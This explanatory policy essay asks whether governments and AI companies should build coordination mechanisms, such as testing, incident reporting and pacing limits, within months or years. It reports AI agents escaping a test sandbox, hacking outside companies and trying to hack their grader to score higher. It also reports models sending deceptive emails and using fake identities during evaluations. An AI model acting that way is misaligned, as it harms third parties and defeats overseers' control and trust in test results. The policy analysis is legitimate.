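# Whether governments and AI companies should build ways to coordinate within months or years

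## What is being timed

Governments and the companies that build advanced AI have begun to set up ways of handling its risks together, from telephone contacts to laws. The time this takes varies widely. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (the "June order"), *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave US agencies 60 days to design a framework for voluntary government review of the most capable models. The European Union took more than two and a half years to bring its AI Act, a binding law, from a proposal in April 2021 to political agreement in December 2023. AI changed during that time. The 2021 proposal did not define general-purpose AI, according to Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), and negotiators were still arguing over how to treat such systems in the last weeks of the talks.

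Leading AI companies, meanwhile, announce new models every few weeks. That gap might justify a deadline of months for building coordination between governments and companies. They could also take years, or prepare now and act when events require it. The right choice depends largely on what is being timed, because "a new model every few weeks" and "a framework finished in 60 days" can each describe several different things.

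### Models, announcements, releases and records

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Which models qualify changes as models improve, but lawmakers need a fixed threshold. California's SB 53, a state law on AI transparency, sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training. That may already be too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

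The June order relies on a narrower category, the covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their skill at cyber operations. A frontier model with alarming abilities in biology but ordinary ones in hacking could therefore fall outside the order.

An announcement is a company's public statement that a model exists, whether or not outsiders can use it. A release is the point at which people outside the company can use the model, and it may reach a few chosen partners well before everyone else. For example, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was adept at finding weak points in cybersecurity defences, and by early May the White House had opposed a plan to widen access to it, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. The period being timed starts at wide release if the concern is misuse by the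 general public, but before the announcement if the concern is theft of the model or what the company's own staff might do with it.

A record change is a release that beats every earlier model on a chosen measure of capability. Most releases are not record changes. Claude Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview but, by Anthropic's account, scored below it, so it did not change the record. The size and date of a measured acceleration also depend on the measure chosen. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration of 90% to April 2024, using the best score on the group's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. When progress is measured by the length of task that a model can complete, the same analysis finds an acceleration of 40% and dates it to October 2024.

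Someone who counts announcements will thus see a much faster pace than someone who counts records, and may want a much shorter deadline. Both are observing from outside the companies, which increasingly use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges at the start that the world cannot see what happens inside them.

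### From a telephone number to a treaty

A coordination mechanism is a standing arrangement through which companies and governments share information, test models or act together. The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* divides the ability to control a risk into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. Mechanisms vary greatly in how much of each they need, and most also need trust.

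A contact channel is the easiest to build. It needs a few named people on each side who are authorised to speak for their organisations, plus security clearances if the subject is secret. It doesn't require a new law, but a company has to believe that a warning about its own product will not turn up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The June order called for something more ambitious within 30 days, a clearinghouse that would also need engineers. Government and industry would use it to pool the software flaws they find, check them and decide which to patch first.

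Voluntary testing before release is harder because the government needs secure computers and people who can design and run tests that measure the danger. In the United States, much of this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026, the department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

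No statute compels a company to take part, so the arrangement depends on companies trusting the government with their most valuable product before it goes on sale. Under the June order, agencies may have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against leaks by insiders. The order also bars any interpretation that would make the review a compulsory licence. The Joint Commitment, an accord on frontier AI that the White House and six companies made in September 2026, is voluntary as well. That trust can fail for reasons unrelated to testing. Claims Journal noted that Anthropic's two lawsuits with the Pentagon, which had called the company a supply-chain risk, might complicate a testing agreement with it.

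Incident reporting requires less equipment but more legislation. Someone has to define an incident, set a reporting deadline, name the office that receives reports and staff it with people who can recognize the serious ones. Companies can report voluntarily, but they have obvious reasons to keep quiet about their own accidents, so legislators tend to make reporting mandatory. California, New York and Illinois have all passed such laws. Anthropic supported them, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recounts in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

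Binding rules go further because they need an enforcer that can stop a company and then win in court. In the same June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes mandatory outside testing for models above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block the release of any model that failed.

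Rules like these require precise wording, and legislators have to bargain over every number. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), licensed outside bodies would review the largest developers. The bill's July 2026 draft defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but courts need a specific one to apply. OpenAI's June 2026 plan might be faster. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plan would have Congress copy existing and pending state laws into federal law, override the states and strengthen CAISI.

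Legal power partly replaces trust here, because a regulator who can demand a document does not need the company's goodwill to see it. Countries mostly lack such power over each other, which makes an international agreement with verification the hardest mechanism to build. Each government would need technical means of checking what companies in another country are training, and that country would have to accept the checks without fearing for its secrets. Kenneth Abbott offers a partial route in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011). He suggests a framework convention for new technologies, a treaty with international institutions and procedures working under its authority. Its first, modest benefit would be that countries produce information that others could compare with their own.

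A deadline of months means little until someone specifies what is due. Governments and AI companies can exchange telephone numbers in less than a year, but a verified treaty is unlikely to be ready within months.

### Four stages of build time

Build time runs from the decision to create a mechanism until the mechanism does its job, not just until it is announced. In the deciding stage, the people whose consent is needed settle what the mechanism is for and who will run it. An executive order can require only one signature, while a law has to pass a legislature. Designing produces the thresholds, test procedures and confidentiality terms. Staffing fills the posts with qualified people and gives them money and equipment. Operating begins with the first real case, such as when testers examine a model and the company changes something as a result.

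The 60 days and the two and a half years are hard to compare directly because they cover different work, though neither includes any time in operation. The 60 days covered designing a voluntary scheme, after the president had signed off on creating one. The two and a half years in Europe covered both deciding to have a law and designing it, and that law binds companies across 27 countries.

The June order also shows that a mechanism can be on time at one stage and have no clear timetable for the next. Agencies finished the framework on schedule, by 1 August, a White House official told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*), but the leading companies had not seen the details when officials invited them to a briefing. The White House would not say when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).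 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported that it was still unpublished in September. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of covered models among the unknowns.

Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, so testing had not necessarily stopped. But the 60-day deadline applied to a document, which agencies delivered.

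A hiring route can likewise open on time without anyone being hired through it. The order required the federal personnel office to expand its hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists within 60 days, but made all of its provisions subject to available funds. Anyone who proposes a deadline for coordination should therefore specify which stage it applies to, and the useful stage is when coordination is operating.

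### Why the law lags

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. Gary Marchant and colleagues published a book about it in 2011. In his own chapter, Marchant argues that fields such as computing and DNA sequencing were improving exponentially while legislatures, agencies and courts had been getting slower over the same decades, and that both trends were widening the gap.

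One of Marchant's examples is an American law on air pollution. Congress tied the duties of polluted areas to a particular ozone standard, but in the same statute ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to keep updating that standard. Once the agency updated it, the duties no longer made sense. The rule failed because Congress had assumed that conditions would stay the same, not because it had acted too late. Only some of Marchant's remedies, such as expedited rule-making, are therefore about speed. Others make rules easier to change, through expiry dates, compulsory periodic reviews, and broad principles in place of detailed instructions.

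According to Verfassungsblog, the two ways to close the gap are to speed up oversight and to slow down the technology. Speeding up oversight makes it less democratically legitimate. For example, the quickest way to keep the EU's list of high-risk AI uses current is to let the European Commission amend it, but then the elected Parliament and the member states can only block changes, and their approval isn't required.

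Slowing AI development seemed unlikely in 2023, but it is now being seriously proposed as "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models improve, across companies or countries. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for it in September so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that the AI industry should not be left to regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Either way, pacing would require coordination, because rival companies cannot slow down together, or check that the others have, without some mechanism for doing so.

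### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that society can control a technology early in its life but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then businesses have invested, customers have adjusted their habits, and both will resist change.

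People who want speed can cite the second half of this, because if control gets harder every year, the easiest time to build it is now. People who want patience can cite the first half, and China offers them a good example. On 25 November 2022 it issued rules on what it called "deep synthesis" services, among the first anywhere to address generative AI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT five days later. *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) describes how the launch left even the rules' terminology obsolete. Neuillé rightly reads this as a warning against going first. But Chinese regulators had additional rules, written for generative AI, in force by 15 August 2023, less than nine months after the launch, so going first may have set them back fairly little.

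Amodei has used the dilemma for both purposes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he uses it to explain why Anthropic at first asked only for transparency laws, because in 2023 and 2024 the form of the risks was unclear and detailed legislation would probably have missed them. He argues that Mythos has now shown what the cyber risk looks like and that binding rules should follow quickly. The argument is coherent, but it works better for some dangers than for others. He says that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind, which implies that less is known about them. The dilemma could therefore be a reason to act quickly on cyberattacks but more cautiously on rules for AI systems that escape control.

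The dilemma can be avoided. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to decades of success with pollution, aviation and even nuclear power. Often the technology was new but caused harm in familiar ways, or a small number of competent operators could build in layers of precaution. The article also lists cases that have gone worse, among them technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. General-purpose AI models fit that description. But only a handful of companies build the most capable ones, which makes control easier than it would be for, say, cars.

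Collingridge himself drew a different lesson from his dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they read his remedies. He wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, avoid depending on any one of them, and prefer choices they could correct later without too much expense or disruption. For coordination, his advice favours mechanisms that can start small and change course, whenever they begin.

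People take three positions on that date. Supporters of a deadline in months hold that the dangers are now visible and growing faster than institutions can respond, so working mechanisms must exist before many more generations of models arrive. Supporters of a slower build answer that good rules need evidence, trained staff and public consent, which take years to gather, and that hurried rules tend to address the wrong problems. A third group would prepare the mechanisms now and tie their use to triggers, which are measured capabilities or events, agreed in advance, that set off a stated action. Kaplan reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants similar "common limits" that each company would adopt and not cross until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

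## The case for a deadline of months

Some of the people who most want fast action run the companies that build frontier models. Their essays, plans and petitions contain an argument for a deadline of months, though a reader has to assemble it. It has five premises:

1. The capabilities of frontier models change materially within months.
2. Serious harm can follow soon after a new capability appears.
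3. A coordination mechanism has to exist before anyone needs it.
4. Competing companies cannot slow down alone.
5. Without a date, the work of building a mechanism drifts.

If all of these hold, governments and companies should fix a date, some months away, by which a mechanism has to be operating.

Only the claim about changing capabilities could depend on the number of announcements. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who expected new models "every couple of weeks" that would significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions). That version of the claim is wrong if most announcements turn out to be minor updates. A weaker version would still hold, because a single large jump in a year can come too soon for an institution that needs two years to respond.

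The other premises would hold even if companies announced four models a year instead of forty, because they depend on how much damage one model can do, how long institutions take to build, how closely rivals follow each other, and what officials do when nobody is waiting for the result.

### Treebeard and the exponential

Amodei thinks political institutions move too slowly for AI. He opens his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by comparing them to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree while an army is cutting down his forest. Four years earlier, he writes, AI models could hardly program at all, and by 2026 they were producing most of the leading AI companies' code.

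Amodei's forecast relies on scaling laws, the regular improvement that developers see when they train models with more computing power. If the trend lasts "only a year or two longer", he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", by which he means AI with the abilities of a huge population of experts. Counting from June 2026, that would be between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Congress can take several years to act, so it could start work on a law while AI was still of little practical use and finish after AI had reached that level.

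Amodei conceded that governments are often slow "for good reasons", because they hold grave powers and usually shouldn't use them in haste. He saw policymakers becoming more willing to act, but worried that their first moves were "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

The forecast could easily be wrong, and Amodei benefits when people believe that his products are powerful. Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, but more code does not necessarily mean better models. Giansiracusa, a critic in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, takes the growing share of AI-written code to mean that the technology is helpful, and sees no real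 cause for concern.

But the premise requires only material change within months, and Mythos is a clear example. The model found and exploited flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this pushed the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper for the first time.

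### How soon harm could follow

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that he thought AI progress had sped up again. Since about that summer it had been "advancing drastically faster", mainly because models were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an accident at OpenAI.

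OpenAI had disclosed the accident on 21 July. Its AI agents escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Modal Labs and the model-hosting firm Hugging Face, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei describes a swarm that tried to hack the system grading it and in which individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

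His argument assumes that AI becomes more capable while its misalignment stays the same. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forecast also assumes that defences don't improve much in the meantime. The accident itself is better evidence than the forecast. It happened during a test inside the company, so a mechanism that starts only when a company submits a finished model for review would have started too late.

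In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, warned in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that within 18 months open-source models could have today's dangerous cyber capabilities and pose graver biological and nuclear threats. He also stressed that the big companies' own future models would be dangerous. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw one that runs on its own servers. Delay might matter even more for biology, because attackers there have a strong advantage over defenders, as Amodei points out in a footnote to the June essay.

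These warnings put the danger somewhere between March 2027 and January 2028. Those dates are guesses about when harm could arrive, so work on any safeguard has to start earlier by however long it takes to build. If Congress needed three years, a law begun in mid-2026 would miss all of those dates. A voluntary testing body that took six months to set up would have been ready before all of them if work had begun in mid-2026, but would miss the earliest if work began in December 2026.

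### Tools before they are needed

In June 2026 an export-control order from Washington froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". The government could act quickly, but neither side knew what would justify lifting the order.

Quartz (2026) reported in early June that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, wanted leading developers and governments to have a coordinated way to slow or temporarily pause AI development. Their Anthropic post, *When AI builds itself*, warned that AI that fully builds itself might make it easier for humans to lose control.

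Employees across the industry took up the idea on 28 July in a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. *Pacing the Frontier* says that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this is not guaranteed. AI companies believe they may be close to automating their own research, and progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Society therefore "may need the option to buy time", but competition discourages each company and country from slowing on its own, and the tools for a joint slowdown do not exist. The signatories ask only that the US government support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

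The statement names no date and does not call for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) describes the tools as being for slowing development "if it ever becomes necessary". Mowshowitz, who endorsed the statement, thinks this was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to slow down. OpenAI also endorsed it, but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

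The signatories include senior leaders such as Amodei and Kaplan from Anthropic, Pachocki and the chief research officer Mark Chen from OpenAI, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. A copy of the list saved on the first day has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous and 533 worked at Anthropic (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Willison (2026) reported a total of 1,324 by 2 August. Most employees did not sign, however. Andrew Trask divided the signatures by staff numbers from LinkedIn and estimated that 9.8% of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind (reproduced in Mowshowitz).

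Some signatories wanted faster action than the text they signed called for. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said it was urgent to start building now because many experts thought an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI research, was plausible within two years. Nate Soares, an outside critic from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, objected that the wording was too soft. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control, and he doubted that security measures or oversight would help much after that.

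So the statement is good evidence that many insiders want the tools built early, but weaker evidence for a deadline of months, because someone who expects to need the tools in 2035 could also have signed it.

Amodei's September essay is closer to a building plan. Its three steps are:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as the nonprofit METR, access like that of an employee. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
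- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in this order, but each involves more parties than the one before and would probably take longer. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that it had begun working with them by the end of November. One company and a willing evaluator can evidently start within three months, but this is little evidence of how long the US and Chinese governments would take to reach an agreement.

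When people proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much better subjects, and he believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend.

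### Why the companies don't slow down by themselves

Companies that want a way to slow AI development could slow their own. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing, which went ahead in November. That month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

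Anthropic replies that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the world lacks. Downes's commentary on Amodei's essay quotes this line second-hand. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, each of two companies does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though they would prefer that both slow down. The same reasoning applies between countries, and American companies and officials fear that slowing alone would give China the lead.

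The companies might have a milder problem, which economists call an assurance problem, where each would willingly slow down if it could be sure that its rivals had done so too. The difference affects how quickly a mechanism could work. Embedded evaluators can provide assurance, and companies can invite them in without a new law. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would break the agreement whenever it would benefit from doing so, so someone has to be able to punish it. Karpf makes a related point about Amodei's comparison with supervisors who work inside banks, arguing that they have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

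Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is trapped in a race or merely says so, since it keeps racing either way. Its voluntary sacrifices are better evidence. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the delay's main purposes were to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. The company also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier-advancing model to improve later ones, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

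Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seem not to have minded the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, although one morning's price is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost.

Amodei's argument calls for a longer delay. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but to gain that time Anthropic would need roughly nine to seventeen six-week delays, and its rivals would probably pass it after the second. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critique of the company, suggests that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month when it most wants one. On that estimate, a single six-week delay would use up the whole lead.

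The reply is therefore much more convincing about a year-long slowdown, when rivals would carry on and the dangerous capabilities would appear anyway, than about a company's own accidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an OpenAI test, and OpenAI could have prevented that without anyone's permission. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Companies can also let in evaluators and protect their weights without waiting for a treaty.

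A cautious company may not need to be in front. Amodei argues that the leader can pull others towards safer habits. For example, when recruits tell rival employers which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, those employers take more interest in that practice. He admits that leading also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company can set a good example from second place, and that Anthropic's approach encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well.

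Even companies that want to slow down together may need the government's help first. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk violating antitrust law, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without official support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". If that is right, the companies could begin talking now, and the case for a quick government mechanism would have to rest more on the need for verification and penalties.

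### Who names a date

The claim that work without a deadline drifts has the least supporting argument of the five. The June order offers a little support, since agencies met the deadline for designing its framework and the White House then set no date for using it. But this is only one case, and the work might have stalled even with a second deadline.

Amodei gives a political reason for hurrying. He thinks visible dangers, early economic effects and a public backlash have made policymakers unusually open to acting, and he calls this a "window of opportunity". Such periods end, and a mechanism that exists by then is harder to abandon than one officials are still discussing. But policymakers may be becoming even more open to acting. Lotz reported at the end of November that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI were growing.

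Even so, most of the people who urge speed leave out the date.

| Who | What they want | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, July 2026 | A US standards body that tests frontier models | Within months, ideally operating before the end of 2026 |
| Guterres, November 2026 | A global framework for managing AI risks | Within a year |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Mandatory testing, with power to block a release | No date |
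| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools for a coordinated slowdown | No date |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Embedded evaluators, then wider coordination | First step at once for Anthropic, no date for the others |

*We Must Act Now*, a statement on AI's economic effects from 13 July, is one of the appeals that set no deadline, despite its title. More than 200 economists, researchers and executives urged governments and businesses to prepare immediately, according to the law firm CMS (2026). Unlike "before year-end", "immediately" gives no date after which they would be late, though it sounds stricter.

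On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop the framework within a year and to back it with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That would be fast for a global agreement, but the year ends in November 2027, two months after the latest date in Amodei's September warning. Countries would still need time after that to put the framework into operation.

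Hassabis has the tightest timetable and the most detailed plan. He would base a new body on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under government supervision. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for deception and for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities. Most of its board members would be independent. If the dangers grew, it could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

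According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the other chief executives want different institutions. Amodei prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from the start. Altman has proposed a US-led international forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. Critics suspect that any of these could entrench the largest companies. A deadline of months leaves little time to settle who should hold the power, so it favours Hassabis's design, which can start without a new law.

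It can start that way because companies would take part voluntarily. Hassabis wants testing to become compulsory later, so that a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. He gives no date for that stage, saying only that it "could quickly follow" once the tests have proved effective.

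## The case for taking years

Supporters of a slower approach think most of the work is in moving from voluntary testing to compulsory rules. These rules bind companies that had no part in drafting them and can stay in force long after the danger that prompted them has changed.

Almost everyone who favours taking years does so because their aims take time. Some want open debate, while others want better evidence or protection for small companies. New models come out often, but organisations are slow to adopt them, so there may also be more time than there seems.

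### People outside the room

When a US agency makes a binding rule in the ordinary way, it publishes a draft, invites comments and has to answer the serious ones. People harmed by the rule can then challenge it in court. The process is slow because it gives people who weren't involved at the start a chance to find mistakes while officials can still fix them. Legislatures hold hearings and amend bills for much the same reason.

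The June order's framework is voluntary, so officials could skip most of this. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules, said that the rulebook "doesn't work" if only tech companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, wants less regulation but also objected to the secrecy, complaining of a "de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than anything the Biden administration had produced.

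The Joint Commitment drew similar criticism. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord is only "morally binding", leaves audits to the companies' own boards and assigns no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. Governments in the Global South had no part in it.

Even AI companies disagree about how they should be governed. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of five developers. Anthropic proposes an agency that could block a model's release, whereas Google would have developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision. Meta rejects any review before release and warns that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed by even a month. Officials who had to choose within weeks would probably pick one of these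 plans, since few other groups have one ready. Pielemeier and colleagues want governance that includes more people, respects human rights and makes clear who is liable when something goes wrong.

Outsiders can also challenge coordination in court. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI in breach of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. The suit may well fail, but it raises the question of whether a slowdown would harm the people who pay for AI, and a hurried antitrust exemption could stop judges from ever answering it.

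Haste explains only some of these complaints. The White House could have published the framework on the day agencies finished it. Inviting a consumer group and some smaller developers to the briefing would have taken days, not years.

Delay also leaves outsiders exposed to powers governments already have. When the US government froze Anthropic's best models overnight in June, nobody consulted the customers who relied on them. Agreed procedures would have given those customers some protection, and until such procedures exist, officials will have to improvise.

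The more a mechanism can force people to do, the more procedural safeguards it needs. A shared telephone number needs few because it takes away nobody's rights, but an agency that can block a product needs hearings, published tests and a way for companies to challenge its decisions in court. A legislature could easily spend years on those. One compromise is to start with a voluntary testing program that expires after, say, 18 months unless the legislature renews it.

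Critics have reason to distrust even temporary schemes, because these acquire staff, budgets and defenders that make them hard to abandon. People who want a fast deadline see this as an advantage, but it is a problem for anyone who had no say in the design.

### Rules about the wrong things

Amodei himself makes the argument from ignorance in a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", where he warns that when a technology is advancing rapidly it is "very easy to set rules about the wrong things". This is the early half of the Collingridge dilemma, when regulators don't yet know what effects a technology will have. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) gives a current example. Legislators in Utah and Washington state want AI companion apps to remind users, in some cases every hour, that they are using AI. Nobody knows whether the reminders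 work, and they might teach people to ignore more important warnings. Many such state laws also lack an expiry date and adequate support for collecting data, so legislators may never find out whether they work.

The proposals for slowing AI are newer still. Anthropic had shown a draft federal bill to a few congressional offices, and someone passed a version to the press in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft left some things out, partly because ideas such as those in Amodei's September essay were so new. He said Anthropic was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the company that proposed pacing can't yet draft it as law, Congress would struggle to do so by a fixed date.

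The June framework may have suffered from being written quickly. It reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. It also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including the Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. Haste is only one possible explanation for this omission. Officials may have excluded open-weight models deliberately, since a voluntary American review has little influence over Chinese developers.

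Inexperienced testers can also do damage. In August Meta disclosed that one of its models, Muse Spark 1.1, had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. An outside testing firm, Irregular, had misconfigured the test and given the model access to the internet. A government testing body that opened before its engineers were ready could cause the kind of accidents it was meant to prevent.

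However, waiting does not produce the missing knowledge. Much of what people know about these accidents comes from bodies that were already running tests. In July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safeguards, and its researchers still don't fully understand why the models turned to real targets. But it is now building network controls and live monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier, and it could hardly have designed them without running the tests.

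Congress could also include Frazier's remedies (expiry dates and compulsory data collection) in a law it passed quickly. The harder disagreement is over how much proof to demand before intervening. Frazier would reserve intervention for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". That standard works if small accidents come before large ones, as they have so far in cybersecurity, but it works badly for any danger whose first clear proof is a disaster.

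### The companies already at the table

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain it. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was to blame for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups.

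Sacks became more specific in March 2026, when he said that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime", in which companies would need Washington's approval to release new models or to sell AI chips anywhere. He conceded that its motives might be ideological, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy site. By August he was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

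After Amodei's September essay, Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that they needed relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also denied that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named, was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. Erick Erickson quotes both remarks in his Patriot Post column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He says Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote most of it. The column also points out that an audit costs roughly the same whatever a company's size, so a large developer can absorb it easily and a startup may not, whereas legal liability grows with the harm a product does.

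The Trump administration seems to share some of this suspicion. AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could slow down together, and the administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

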